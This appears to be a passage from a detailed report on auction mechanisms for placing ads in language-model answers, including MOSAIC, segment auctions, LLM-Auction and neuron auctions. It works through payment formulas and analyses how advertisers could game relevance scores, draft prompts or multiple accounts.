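| 0.25 | Beta | Beta |
| 0 | Beta | Beta |

The linear rule produced joint ads over a much wider range of shares than the log-linear rule did. Under the log-linear rule, the ad went from mentioning only Alpha to mentioning only Beta as Alpha's share fell from 0.55 to 0.4, so a small change in share could remove a company from the ad.

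A second demonstration replaced the airline with a competitor, "Gamma Hotel". No ad named both companies, which is sensible for rivals. But when the bids were nearly equal, the linear rule mixed the two models' brand names, producing a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel". Gamma's name also reappeared at a lower share than "Beta Hotel" did. The researchers expect further training to fix the names.

Several of the ads promise 20% off, one offers a free fourth night, and one offers a week at the resort for $1,000, although the prompts mention no prices or discounts. The paper doesn't discuss these offers, which could mislead a real customer even if every bidder were honest.

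These are single outputs chosen to illustrate the idea. They are reasonable evidence that blended ads can read well, but they don't test the payment rule or how bidders would behave.

### Has later work dropped the assumption?

Four of the five researchers returned to the problem in a broader setting in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024). They note that the token auction assumed bidders submit their models truthfully, and they allow bidders to misreport both what they want and what they know about users. They show that payments based only on the bidders' reports can't always produce the best outcome. They propose settling payments later, using evidence such as clicks, follow-up questions or time spent reading. A bidder also pays more the further it pulls the output towards its own preferences.

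With good enough evidence, each bidder's best choice is then to be honest, provided the others are honest too. This is a weaker guarantee than a truthful mechanism gives, and the evidence can be hard to get. Bergemann and colleagues describe an advertiser with a high value per click and a low click rate, like advertiser A in the earlier example. A's clicks were worth $5 each and 40% of viewers clicked on its ad, while B's were worth $3 and 80% clicked. If the winner pays the runner-up's value for each click, A can claim that everyone clicks on its ad, win the slot and pay $3 for clicks worth $5. To price the slot correctly, the platform needs to know how often people would have clicked on B's ad, which it didn't show.

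In *Token-Level Advertising*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption at the level of tokens. At each step of their auction, LAMA, every bidder reports how much it would value the text continuing with each possible token. The platform converts these reports into probabilities, starting from what its own model would have written, and gradually shifts weight towards the bidders whose preferred continuations keep appearing. At the end, one advertiser wins the placement. Liu and colleagues prove that a bidder that has reported honestly up to any point in the text does best to keep doing so, whatever the others report.

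Part of the proof relies on a ledger. The values a bidder reports for the next tokens must be consistent with the value it reported for the text so far:

V(text so far) = β · ln Σ π(t) · exp(V(text + t)/β)

where π(t) is the platform's own probability for token t and β sets how strongly the auction resists departures from it. Take β = 1 and two equally likely tokens. A bidder that has declared a value of 1.43 can report 2 for one token and 0 for the other. It can't then claim 3 for the first, because even if it gave the second an extremely low value, the highest consistent claim would be about 2.13. A bidder therefore can't wait for a favourable sentence and then inflate everything. The ledger does nothing about a lie at the very first step, which the payment rule has to deter.

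In Liu and colleagues' design, one shared model calculates such reports for advertisers. The platform trains this model on feedback about how ads perform and gives it each advertiser's ad text, landing page and targeting information. The proof covers only exact reports. It doesn't address whether advertisers could sway the shared model through the wording of their landing pages, which would again give them a reason to write for a model.

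In simulations with three advertisers in each of three markets, LAMA earned about 11% more revenue than the best alternative and scored about the same for answer quality. LAMA's answers scored about 67 and the unmodified model's about 53, but the quality score partly measures how natural and factual the ads are, so it doesn't show whether users would prefer no ad.

Other designs avoid the problem because advertisers don't submit models. In *LLM-Auction*, they submit bids and fixed ads. In *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026), the platform finds the parts of its own network most associated with each brand and amplifies them. The token auction as published still depends on advertisers submitting their models honestly, but its successors show that an auction can influence text token by token without that assumption.

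### What a platform could require

The published proposals mostly limit how much ads can change what the platform's model would have written. Bergemann and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and *LLM-Auction* all include a penalty based on KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, add a reserve price that excludes any ad that would not increase the total benefit.

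The measures below are inferences, and nobody seems to have tested them in a token auction. A platform that did accept bidders' models could also require each bidder to register its model and prompt, and then run a fixed version itself. This would stop bidders from switching to a more aggressive model for valuable queries or in response to a rival, though they could still register an exaggerated model in the first place.

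A cap on how far a bidder's model can diverge from the platform's own model would limit the exaggeration. Suppose the platform's model gives "Large" a probability of 0.5. The KL divergence from it is 0.19 for a claim of 0.8 and 0.69 for a claim of 1.0. With a cap of 0.2, bidder 1 could submit its true preference but not the false one. However, bidder 2, whose true preference is 1.0, would have to understate it. A bidder whose true preference is 0.6 could still claim 0.8. Caps are also hard to set for whole ads, since the brand name may be the one place where a large divergence is legitimate.

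The strictest option is to let bidders supply only facts about their products and have the platform write the prompts. Dütting and colleagues make a related suggestion, that one general advertising model with a prompt for each advertiser could replace separate models. If the platform wrote the prompts, bidders would have little room to misreport probabilities, but they would have to trust the platform to calculate their reports even though it also collects their payments.

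*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a similar conflict of interest, in which a company charges by the token and only the company can see which tokens its model produced. The paper proposes that an auditor with access to the model's next-token probabilities run an ongoing statistical test. An auditor of a token auction would need the same access, along with the registered prompts and a record of the random draws, because the platform could otherwise favour draws that increase payments.

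## MOSAIC: an auction in which truthful reporting is the best strategy

In Google's token auction, the platform can't tell whether a bidder's model reflects what the bidder wants. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken propose an alternative, MOSAIC, in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*. Each advertiser reports how much several complete answers would be worth to it, instead of submitting a model, and the platform chooses among those answers. In the version presented at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, the researchers state that reporting these values truthfully is an advertiser's best strategy. The platform doesn't have to retrain its model for each new set of advertisers.

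### From drafts to an answer

The starting point is a reference model, the platform's ordinary model answering with no advertising. MOSAIC then works in five steps.

1. A language model drafts several candidate answers to the user's question. Its prompt can include descriptions of the advertisers.
2. Each advertiser reports a reward for each candidate, meaning what it would gain if the user received that answer.
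3. The platform gives each candidate a weight, which is higher if the rewards are high and if the reference model would have been likely to write it.
4. The platform draws one candidate at random in proportion to the weights and shows it to the user.
5. The platform charges each advertiser according to how its reports changed the candidates' chances.

The weight of a candidate y is

w(y) = [π_ref(y) / π_gen(y)] · exp(Σ rᵢ(y) / τ)

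Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model writes y, π_gen(y) is the probability that the drafting model writes it, and rᵢ(y) is advertiser i's reported reward for y. The fraction corrects for the drafting prompt. If the prompt makes an answer ten times as common among the drafts, each copy gets a tenth of the weight.

With more and more drafts, the draw approaches the target distribution:

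π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(Σ rᵢ(y) / τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A platform would end up with the same distribution if it could perfectly retrain its model to maximise the advertisers' total reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The penalty is there to protect the user, on the assumption that the reference model already gives good answers.

The parameter τ sets how much reward it takes to move the answer away from what the reference model would have written. Suppose someone asks how to get a wine stain out of a carpet. The model drafts two equally likely answers, and only the first mentions a cleaning product. The product's seller has a reward of 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second, and no other advertiser takes part. The table includes the seller's payment, which the next part explains.

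| τ | Probability of the first answer | Seller's payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.164 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | 0.069 |

Lowering τ gives advertisers more influence, but in this example it doesn't always earn the platform more. With no competing advertiser, the seller pays only for moving the answer away from the reference model. At τ = 0.1, the platform values staying close to that model so little that it charges little for a large change.

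### What each advertiser pays

Advertiser i's payment is

pᵢ = E[rᵢ] − τ · ln Σ π₋ᵢ(y) · exp(rᵢ(y) / τ)

The first term is the advertiser's average reported reward under the final probabilities. In the second term, π₋ᵢ(y) is the probability candidate y would have if the platform ignored advertiser i's report. When there is only one advertiser and the drafts come from the reference model, π₋ᵢ(y) is candidate y's share of the drafts.

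For the cleaning product at τ = 1, the average reward is 0.731, and the second term is ln(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.620. The seller therefore pays 0.111 and keeps 0.620.

The second term combines two parts. If W is the total weight of all the candidates and W₋ᵢ is the total without advertiser i's report, then

pᵢ = E[rᵢ] − τ · ln W + τ · ln W₋ᵢ

The first two terms are enough to make truthful reporting the best strategy. The last term is an offset that the advertiser's own report can't change, so it doesn't affect that incentive. It removes the credit the advertiser would otherwise get for value that everyone else created, so the advertiser's net gain equals what its participation adds to social welfare. Social welfare here means the advertisers' total reward minus the penalty for diverging from the reference model. MOSAIC thus applies the principle behind the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism to a random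 draw of answers.

The formula also simplifies to τ times the KL divergence between the final probabilities and the probabilities without the advertiser's report. An advertiser therefore pays nothing if its report leaves the probabilities unchanged, and pays more the further its report shifts them.

An advertiser may have to pay just to keep its answer as likely as it was before the auction. Suppose a second seller has a reward of 1 for the second answer and 0 for the first. The two reports cancel out, and each answer again has a probability of 0.5. Each seller pays 0.120 and keeps 0.380, which is more than the 0.269 it would get if it alone stayed out and its rival's report made its answer less likely. Without the auction, each would have had 0.5 and paid nothing. The platform earns 0.240, and the user sees the same mix of answers as before.

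### Why exaggerating loses money

In the example with one seller, the seller can claim that the first answer is worth more or less than its true reward of 1. These are the results at τ = 1:

| Claimed reward for the first answer | Probability of the first answer | Payment | True net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.030 | 0.592 |
| 1 (true) | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
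| 2 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.553 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.502 | 0.450 |

By claiming 3, the seller gets its preferred answer about 95% of the time but keeps only 0.450. It would do better to report 0 and leave the answer to chance.

Each additional percentage point of probability costs more as the seller claims more. At a claim of c, the next point costs about c hundredths. A point is worth one hundredth to this seller, so it should stop at a claim of 1. In the token auction, bidder 1 could exaggerate its model and buy more probability at the same price per point. MOSAIC prevents bidders from doing the same by exaggerating their rewards, because a larger claim always raises the price of the last point.

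On average, an advertiser that reports truthfully also does at least as well as it would by staying out. An advertiser with no interest in the question can report the same reward for every draft, in which case it does not affect which draft is chosen and pays nothing.

### How many drafts are enough

The target distribution covers every answer the model could write, but the platform can choose only among its drafts. This limit matters most when the reference model rarely mentions the product. Suppose again that there are two possible answers, only one of which mentions the product. The reference model writes that one 5% of the time, and a mention is now worth 3 to the seller. At τ = 1 the target probability of a mention is 0.51. The table shows the average probability of a mention under MOSAIC, depending on how often the drafting prompt leads to one.

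| Share of drafts that mention the product | 5 drafts | 20 drafts | 100 drafts | Unlimited drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

In the first row, the drafts come from the reference model. 77% of the time, none of the five drafts mentions the product, so no reward can help the seller. In the second row, information about the seller makes mentions common enough that five drafts already come close to the target.

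This fits the results of Soumalias and colleagues, who ran MOSAIC with publicly available models on synthetic queries and found that giving the drafting model information about the advertisers significantly improved social welfare. They also report high advertiser value and platform revenue with little computation. These results support the design, but no real advertiser chose what to report, so the case for honest reporting depends on the proof.

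Han and Dai object that MOSAIC needs more computation as the number of advertisers grows, and *LLM-Auction* raises a similar objection about the number of advertisers and candidate answers. With 20 drafts and ten advertisers, a platform has to generate 20 answers and obtain 200 rewards before it can show one answer. That much computation may be acceptable for a question about mortgages but far too much for one about wine stains.

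Han and Dai's auction can choose which advertiser's content to use before the model writes the next part of the answer, with a formula of the same exponential form as MOSAIC's. Unlike MOSAIC, it never has to compare finished drafts, but it also can't account for how well a particular draft presents the product. Han and Dai tested their auction against an earlier one of the same kind, not against MOSAIC, so their results don't show which approach gives better answers for the money.

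The system in *LLM-Auction* needs only one pass through the model, because the model learned to respond to bids during training. But calculating the exact payment that makes truthful reporting the best strategy then requires a sum over every answer the model could have written, whereas MOSAIC sums only over its drafts. *LLM-Auction* instead charges each advertiser its bid multiplied by its expected click rate, which gives profit-maximising advertisers a reason to understate their values.

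The wine-stain example shows by how much. Suppose that users always click on the product in the first answer, that a click is worth 6 to the seller, and that the penalty for leaving the reference model has the same strength as τ = 1. Under the simpler rule, where the seller pays its bid, it does best to bid about 1.3. It then gets the first answer 78.7% of the time and pays about 1.03. Under MOSAIC's rule, it would report 6, get the first answer 99.8% of the time and pay 0.68. In this example, the simpler rule keeps the answer closer to the reference model and brings in more revenue, so a platform might prefer it even apart from the computation it saves. But advertisers have to work out how far below their true value to bid, and the platform no longer learns what an answer is worth to them.

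### Advertisers' text can change the drafts

The truthfulness theorem assumes a fixed set of candidate answers. But the prompt that produces those candidates can include advertisers' descriptions, so an advertiser may still gain by rewriting its description.

The last row of the table above shows what this could achieve. If the seller writes a description so insistent that 95% of the drafts mention its product, the average probability of a mention with five drafts is 0.81, well above the target of 0.51. MOSAIC gives the extra mentions less weight, but 77% of the time all five drafts mention the product, so there is no draft without it to choose.

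If every draft mentions the product and the seller values all the drafts equally, the seller pays nothing because its report can't change the outcome. With unlimited drafts, the same seller would pay an average of 0.87 for a 0.51 probability of being mentioned. A seller that reports its rewards honestly can therefore get more mentions and avoid most of the charge by rewriting its description.

More drafts reduce the problem, as the table shows, but require more computation. A precaution that needs less would be to leave advertisers' descriptions out of the prompt for about half of the drafts. If the platform chooses between the two prompts with equal probability for each draft, the share of drafts that mention the product falls from 95% to 50%. The platform can then calculate π_gen for the mixture of prompts. This puts the seller in the middle row of the table, where all five drafts would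 mention the product only about 3% of the time. An honest seller would lose almost nothing, because that row is already close to the target. Nobody appears to have tested this, and real drafts vary in far more ways than whether they mention the product.

It would also help if the platform wrote the descriptions, as it could write the prompts in a token auction. But every new draft still needs a reward that reflects the advertiser's interests. Software would probably have to assign it, because an advertiser's staff can't grade 20 answers while a user waits. If the platform's software infers the rewards from the advertiser's own material, MOSAIC has the same gap as LAMA, and the wording of that material may affect the rewards as well as the drafts.

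*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2026) describes a system that gives the sources of a summary an incentive to provide accurate text. The system breaks a draft into individual claims, determines each source's position on every claim, and rewards informative agreement between sources. It doesn't need the right answers in advance. However, a system that rewards agreement is vulnerable to sources that secretly share an owner, and this weakness is more serious in MOSAIC.

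### One advertiser posing as two

MOSAIC's proof protects against a bidder that misreports its rewards, but not against a bidder that submits several reports under different names. Soumalias and colleagues don't appear to consider this, or collusion between separate advertisers. The wine-stain seller, whose true reward for the first answer is 1, can gain a great deal by opening a second account:

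| Reports for the first answer | Probability of the first answer | Total payment | True net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account claims 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| Two accounts claim 0.5 each | 0.731 | 0.053 | 0.678 |
| Two accounts claim 3 each | 0.998 | 0.077 | 0.920 |

A seller that splits an honest claim between two accounts pays about half as much for the same answer. Exaggerating with both accounts is much more profitable. Although a claim of 3 was a costly mistake with a single account, a seller that exaggerates with two gets its preferred answer almost every time and pays less than an honest bidder.

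This happens because the platform charges each account only for the change its report makes on top of the other's. One account alone would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.953, and the second raises it only to 0.998. The platform calculates each account's charge as if the other had already reported, so each pays only for the small increase from 0.953 to 0.998, and neither pays for the large increase from 0.5 to 0.953.

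Separate companies can try the same thing, but it is harder for them. Suppose two shops sell the cleaning product, and each has a true reward of 1 for the first answer. The table shows each shop's net gain, with the first shop's listed first.

| | Second shop claims 1 | Second shop claims 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **First shop claims 1** | 0.814, 0.814 | 0.970, 0.741 |
| **First shop claims 3** | 0.741, 0.970 | 0.959, 0.959 |

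The shops do better if both exaggerate than if both are honest. But the truthfulness theorem guarantees that each would do better still by reporting honestly while the other exaggerated. This makes an agreement to exaggerate hard to sustain unless the shops can monitor each other or expect to meet in many later auctions. A company with two accounts doesn't have this problem because it controls both reports.

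Identity checks are therefore as important to MOSAIC as the payment formula. If the platform knows that two accounts belong to the same company, it can add their reports and charge for the combined effect. In the example, claims of 3 and 3 become one claim of 6. The company would then pay 0.676 and keep only 0.322, so exaggerating would again leave it worse off than reporting truthfully. Common ownership is one of the easier cases to detect. It would be harder to decide how to treat a manufacturer and an independent shop that both benefit when an answer praises the same product, because each may be reporting its own reward honestly.

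### An honest report can favour a misleading answer

An advertiser's true reward for an answer is what it earns from that answer, and a false claim can earn a lot. Suppose one draft states a vacuum cleaner's battery life accurately, while another claims twice the actual figure and would sell more vacuum cleaners. A seller that reports its rewards truthfully will report a higher one for the second draft, so MOSAIC will make that draft more likely to be chosen.

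The reference model's tendency to avoid such answers protects the user. If that model would write the misleading answer 1% of the time and the accurate one otherwise, then at τ = 1 an extra reward of 1 raises the misleading answer's probability to only 2.7%, but an extra reward of 5 raises it to 60%. The seller would pay the platform heavily for this, but none of that money would go to the person who bought the vacuum cleaner.

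Raising τ would make the misleading answer less likely, but it would also weaken every harmless recommendation. The platform would do better to check the drafts for false claims before asking advertisers to report their rewards, and discard any that fail. Because the check wouldn't depend on the reports, advertisers would still do best to report truthfully about the remaining drafts.

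## Auctions that insert ads into the answer by relevance score

With MOSAIC, the platform writes several complete answers and shows only one. Choosing the ad first and then writing a single answer around it would take less computation. Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues (2024), at Maryland and Google, designed an auction that does this in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation*. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents related to a question and gives them to the model before it writes. The auction system looks up ads in the same way.

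### The segment auction

The auction splits the answer into segments, which can be sentences, paragraphs or the whole text, and picks an ad for each one. The retrieval system gives ad i a relevance score qᵢ, its advertiser bids bᵢ per click, and the ad wins the segment with probability

xᵢ = bᵢqᵢ / Σ bⱼqⱼ

The model then writes the segment to mention and link to the winner. Doubling an ad's relevance score raises its chance of winning as much as doubling its bid.

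To make the draw, the auction multiplies each ad's bᵢqᵢ by a random factor, and the highest product wins. (The factors come from a distribution that produces exactly the probabilities above.) Once the factors are drawn, this is an ordinary weighted second-price auction with a charge per click, so an honest bid is best whatever the draw. If W is the sum of the rivals' bids times their relevance scores, the average payment works out as

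pᵢ = (W/qᵢ) · [ln((qᵢbᵢ + W)/W) − qᵢbᵢ/(qᵢbᵢ + W)]

Dividing pᵢ by xᵢ gives the average price of a click when the ad appears.

An auction that only wanted to maximise the advertisers' total value would always pick the highest bᵢqᵢ. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that their draw instead maximises what they call logarithmic social welfare, which is equivalent to maximising

Σ vᵢqᵢ ln xᵢ

where vᵢ is the value of a click to advertiser i. The logarithm falls without limit as xᵢ approaches zero, so every ad has to keep some chance of appearing. The researchers describe this as a balance between efficiency and fairness, but the fairness is towards advertisers. Someone asking about novels gains nothing from a coffee shop's guaranteed chance of a mention. The auction also has no option to leave a segment without an ad.

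The proofs assume that clicks in different segments add up and that an ad's relevance stays the same across segments. They also assume that the relevance score is proportional to the probability of a click. A bidder that rewrites its text to score higher in the retrieval system breaks this last assumption.

### Two ads and an inflated score

Advertisers A and B from this report's first example honestly bid $5 and $3, and their true click probabilities are 0.4 and 0.8. The table shows what happens as A rewrites its text to raise its measured relevance without changing its product or bid.

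| A's measured relevance | Chance that A appears | A's average price per click | A's profit per question | Chance of a click on either ad | Platform's revenue per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (true) | 45% | $2.00 | $0.55 | 62% | $0.85 |
| 0.6 | 56% | $1.84 | $0.70 | 58% | $0.84 |
| 0.8 | 63% | $1.71 | $0.82 | 55% | $0.81 |
| 1.0 | 68% | $1.60 | $0.92 | 53% | $0.77 |

A's best bid is still $5, but A appears more often and pays less per click as its score becomes less accurate.

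Randomness reduces the damage from a rewrite. Raising A's score from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 10 percentage points to its chances in the segment auction, whereas in the ordinary second-price auction it took the slot away from B completely. But any increase in score improves A's chances in the segment auction, even one too small to move A past B. Rewriting methods with modest effects are therefore more worthwhile there than in a second-price auction.

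The platform also has less reason to notice the rewrite, which costs it about a cent per showing here, compared with 40 cents in the ordinary auction. A platform that watches only its revenue would miss the rewrite, but comparing each ad's actual clicks with its predicted clicks would reveal it.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues suggest standard calibration methods for turning relevance scores into click probabilities. One of these, Platt scaling, fits a single curve to the scores of all ads. It can correct a system that is generally overconfident, but it can't detect when clever wording has inflated one ad's score. The platform needs that ad's own click record to detect this.

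Their experiments used no click data. Relevance was the similarity between embeddings, and the request was always for books like *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Over 500 trials with four invented advertisers, the ads' average relevance was 0.69 of the maximum with relevance weighting and 0.55 with bids alone. But the answers were about as similar to the ones the model wrote without ads in both cases (0.700 with relevance weighting and 0.698 without it). Either the similarity measure is too crude to detect a difference, or a forced ad disrupts a three-sentence answer about equally whatever it promotes.

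Choosing three ads at once for the whole answer and letting the model place them raised the similarity to 0.715 but cut revenue by about a third.

### Letting the ordinary answer compete

Han and Dai enter the organic answer's source material in the auction as a candidate of its own. This organic content could be a Wikipedia page, for example, and in their experiments it is a short factual summary written by a model. It has a relevance score q₀ and a value f(q₀), which rises with relevance. An ad can take part only if

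bᵢqᵢ ≥ f(q₀)

In other words, each advertiser faces a minimum bid of f(q₀)/qᵢ. The better the organic content, the higher the minimum.

In the first experiment, a user asks what to visit in Hawaii. The organic content has a relevance q₀ of 0.80, and Han and Dai set f(q₀) = 2q₀^0.8, which is about 1.67. The minimum bids below follow from their figures.

| Advertiser | Bid | Relevance | Minimum bid | Admitted? |
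|---|---|---|---|---|
| SunWing (airline) | 3 | 0.62 | 2.70 | yes |
| TropicStay (holiday rentals) | 3 | 0.67 | 2.50 | yes |
| WanderBite (restaurant app) | 2 | 0.61 | 2.74 | no |
| NovaSkin (skincare) | 2 | 0.49 | 3.41 | no |
| GridPower (phone chargers) | 1 | 0.59 | 2.84 | no |

The ads that pass then compete with the organic content for each sentence. A candidate's chance of being chosen is proportional to its relevance times an exponential of its value, so an ad that passes may still not appear, and some sentences contain no ad. In the segment auction's sample answer to the same question, the second sentence contains advice to the visitor to protect their skin with NovaSkin.

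Han and Dai prove that admitting an ad increases total welfare exactly when the ad meets its minimum bid. Welfare means the advertisers' value from clicks plus the value of the organic content. They also prove that honest bidding is each advertiser's best strategy and that no honest bidder loses by taking part. Another version of their auction chooses a set of ads at once, uses Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, and has the same guarantees. (Hajiaghayi and colleagues describe their multi-ad version as a random mixture of truthful auctions, but Han and Dai object that it has no formal guarantee.) All these results again assume that relevance scores are proportional to click probabilities.

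They compared the two designs in four scenarios with 100 trials each. These are the results for Hawaii, where the last column multiplies the two before it:

| Auction | Ads per answer | Revenue per ad | Approximate revenue per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Dai, ads can repeat | 2.15 | 1.64 | 3.53 |
| Han and Dai, no repeats | 1.67 | 1.63 | 2.72 |
| Han and Dai, set of ads | 2.00 | 1.07 | 2.14 |
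| Segment auction, ads can repeat | 3.00 | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Segment auction, no repeats | 3.00 | 1.06 | 3.18 |
| Segment auction, set of ads | 3.00 | 0.88 | 2.64 |

Han and Dai emphasise revenue per ad, which is mostly higher in their design because the minimum bid sets a price floor. But their auction shows fewer ads, and only the version with repeats earned more per answer than its counterpart, by a small margin. In all four scenarios, their version that chooses a set of ads earned less per ad than the segment auction with repeats.

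The gain for users is easier to believe. Answers from the new design were closer to the model's ad-free answers, as expected when some sentences have no ad.

A third scenario shows that an advertiser can win a placement with an ad that hardly fits the answer if it bids enough. The user again wants books like *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and the most relevant advertiser is an online bookshop with a score of 0.70 and a bid of 1. A warehouse store (0.51) and a coffee shop (0.49) each bid 3. The auction multiplies each advertiser's relevance score by its bid and compares the result with a threshold of about 1.24, so it excludes the bookshop and admits the other two. Han and Dai acknowledge that such ads can read as forced insertions.

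The platform also sets the threshold. Han and Dai multiplied q₀^0.8 by 2 in two scenarios, by 1.5 in the third and by 0.7 in the fourth, where the bids were lower. If they had kept the multiplier at 2 in the fourth scenario, no ad would have qualified. That would have been fine for the user, but a company that depends on advertising revenue will be tempted to lower the multiplier.

### Does the threshold survive an inflated score?

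In Han and Dai's formula, an ad's minimum bid is f(q₀)/qᵢ, where qᵢ is its relevance score, so an advertiser who inflated that score would lower the minimum bid. Han and Dai don't test this kind of manipulation.

Suppose A and B compete with organic content that has a relevance of 0.9 and a value of 2.2. A's true combined score is 5 × 0.4 = 2.0, just under the threshold, and B's is 2.4. If A inflates its relevance to 0.6, its minimum bid falls from $5.50 to $3.67. Using Han and Dai's formula with the same setting as in their experiments, the chances for one sentence are:

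| | No ad | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's score is accurate | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| A's score is inflated | 34% | 32% | 33% |

A now pays about $3.82 for a click worth $5 and makes 15 cents per question, up from nothing. The manipulation is more effective here than in the segment auction, where the same rewrite added only 10 points, because an ad just below a threshold gains the most from a slightly better score.

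The threshold still stops many ads. GridPower, with its bid of 1, would need a relevance of 1.67, and the similarity between two embeddings can't exceed 1. WanderBite would need 0.84, which is higher than the organic content's score. An advertiser bidding 4 would need only 0.42, which is less than NovaSkin's score on a question about Hawaii. The threshold therefore protects least against high bidders, who can also best afford to test and rewrite their text.

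A minimum relevance score that applied regardless of the bid would have kept the coffee shop out of the answer about novels. It wouldn't help against inflated scores, because the same text would inflate the score used for both the minimum and the auction. The two-step ranking of Sun and colleagues is harder to manipulate because an ad has to do well on two different assessments, but both are based on text the bidder wrote.

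Besides using the ad's click record, the platform could have the model write the sentence with and without the ad, then compare which version helps the user more. The model would have to write an extra version only for the few ads that pass the first threshold. The comparison would also have to check whether the ad's claims are true, since a false claim can make an ad look very helpful.

### Who writes the words the user reads

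In all these auctions, the platform's model writes the text that the user sees. This is central to *Auctions with LLM Summaries* (Dubey, Feng and colleagues, 2024). As Hajiaghayi and colleagues describe the paper, the user asks no question, and several advertisers compete for space in a passage of limited length, where the platform's model summarises their ads. The auction determines how prominent each ad is.

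This constraint should help somewhat, because an advertiser can't take more room than it paid for or give the reader instructions in its own words. The platform can also tell its model to leave out boasts.

But a model that isn't told to do this may repeat the advertiser's words. In Han and Dai's experiment, SunWing's ad copy calls the airline "your trusted partner for seamless travel across the Pacific and beyond", and the sample answer to the question about Hawaii repeats the phrase word for word. There, the airline's slogan reads like the assistant's own opinion. This may be worse for the user than an ordinary ad, which at least looks like one.

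Having the platform write the ad text also doesn't stop advertisers from manipulating which ad is selected. The relevance score still comes from the advertiser's description, so a bidder can tailor that description to the ranking system even if no user sees it, as with context hints. To get the full benefit, the platform would have to score the ad on the text its own model wrote from facts it had checked.

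### LLM-Auction: training the model to respond to bids

Alibaba's *LLM-Auction* has the model choose ads as it writes the answer, without a separate selection step. The model receives the user's question and profile, along with the titles and bids of all the candidate ads, and can include any number of those ads in its answer.

The model learns to do this in rounds. It first writes answers to many questions, and the platform records which ads users click. A second model learns from these records to predict clicks. The main model then writes five answers to each question, and each answer receives a score:

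score = Σ bid × predicted chance of a click − penalties

Training makes the model more likely to write the highest-scoring answer and less likely to write those that scored clearly worse. The next round then starts with new clicks.

The design is meant to balance advertisers' value against user experience, but the experiments measure only a few aspects of user experience. The penalties cover excessive ads and formatting errors, and a further term keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The score does not measure whether the answer is true or whether the product suits the user. According to the paper, a platform could add such measures.

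A bidder controls its bid and, in practice, its ad's title, though the theory treats the ad as fixed. The researchers prove that under ideal training a higher bid never lowers an advertiser's expected clicks, and that clicks change smoothly as the bid changes. What the advertiser should bid depends on what it wants, because it pays its own bid for each click:

- An advertiser that wants the most profit should bid below its true value, as in the wine-stain example, and further below it when a higher bid would win few extra clicks or when it already gets many.
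- An advertiser that wants as many clicks as possible, subject to a minimum return on its spending, should bid its value divided by that return. If a click is worth $6 and it wants at least $2 back for every dollar, its best bid is $3, whatever the others do.

The second result is an incentive guarantee, and many advertisers set targets for their return. But the guarantee holds only if the model has reached the theoretical optimum, which the trained model only approximates. Before training, higher bids made no meaningful difference to clicks, but after three rounds of training they consistently brought more.

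The experiments used a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with 100 real ads from an online shopping platform. Another language model played the users. It invented 15,000 questions from 3,000 synthetic profiles, read the answers and decided what to click. These are the results on 3,000 questions held back from training:

| System | Revenue per question | Click rate | Ads per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 70.4 | 44% | 4.42 |
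| Segment auction | 82.2 | 44% | 2.98 |
| MOSAIC | 106.6 | 55% | 3.33 |
| LLM-Auction | 170.9 | 76% | 2.44 |

In simulation, LLM-Auction earned 60% more than MOSAIC while showing fewer ads, but it had trained on clicks from the same simulated user that was used to test it. The simulated click rate of 76% is also far above what real ads get. The researchers report that in a small check, people agreed with the simulated clicks well above chance, and they call the simulation a sandbox rather than a substitute for real feedback.

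The revenue figures also rely on bids that stay the same whatever the auction. Each click is multiplied by a bid drawn at random between 1 and 100. Real advertisers seeking profit would bid less than their true values, so the platform would probably earn less than the table suggests.

Training on clicks changes which manipulations work. If a title sways the model but users ignore the ad, the click predictor should learn this, and the title should lose its advantage after a round or two of training. But a title that misleads users into clicking would gain an advantage, because the score counts every click the same, even if the user is disappointed by what they find. An advertiser could also change its title just after a round of training and benefit until the next one. And since the model reads every title in a single prompt, text in one ad could affect how the model treats the others, as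 it did with the invented cameras in Bing.

### Neuron Auctions: selling changes inside the model

*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* removes the advertiser's text from the auction. A language model contains many thousands of neurons, small units that each produce a number as the model processes text. The researchers look for the neurons that make the model more likely to name a particular brand. For the hotel chain Hyatt, they give the model unfinished sentences recommending a good business hotel and calculate how much each neuron raises the probability of "Hyatt". They subtract the neuron's effect on competing brands, so that neurons that raise the probability of hotel brands in general don't count.

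When an advertiser wins influence, the platform doubles the output of the top neurons for the advertiser's brand while the model writes. The platform sells this influence by the number of neurons, from zero to several hundred, and the model mentions the brand more often as that number rises. Tripling the neurons' output often made the model break down and repeat the brand names.

Each advertiser receives a menu of influence levels and prices. In one example, a user has seen news of a humanitarian crisis and wants to donate "somewhere credible and useful". If the Red Cross pays nothing, it gets the brief mention the model would have given it anyway. If it pays 0.372, the platform amplifies 200 neurons, and the answer gives more detail and a web link. If it pays 0.419, the platform amplifies 700 neurons, and the Red Cross appears much earlier.

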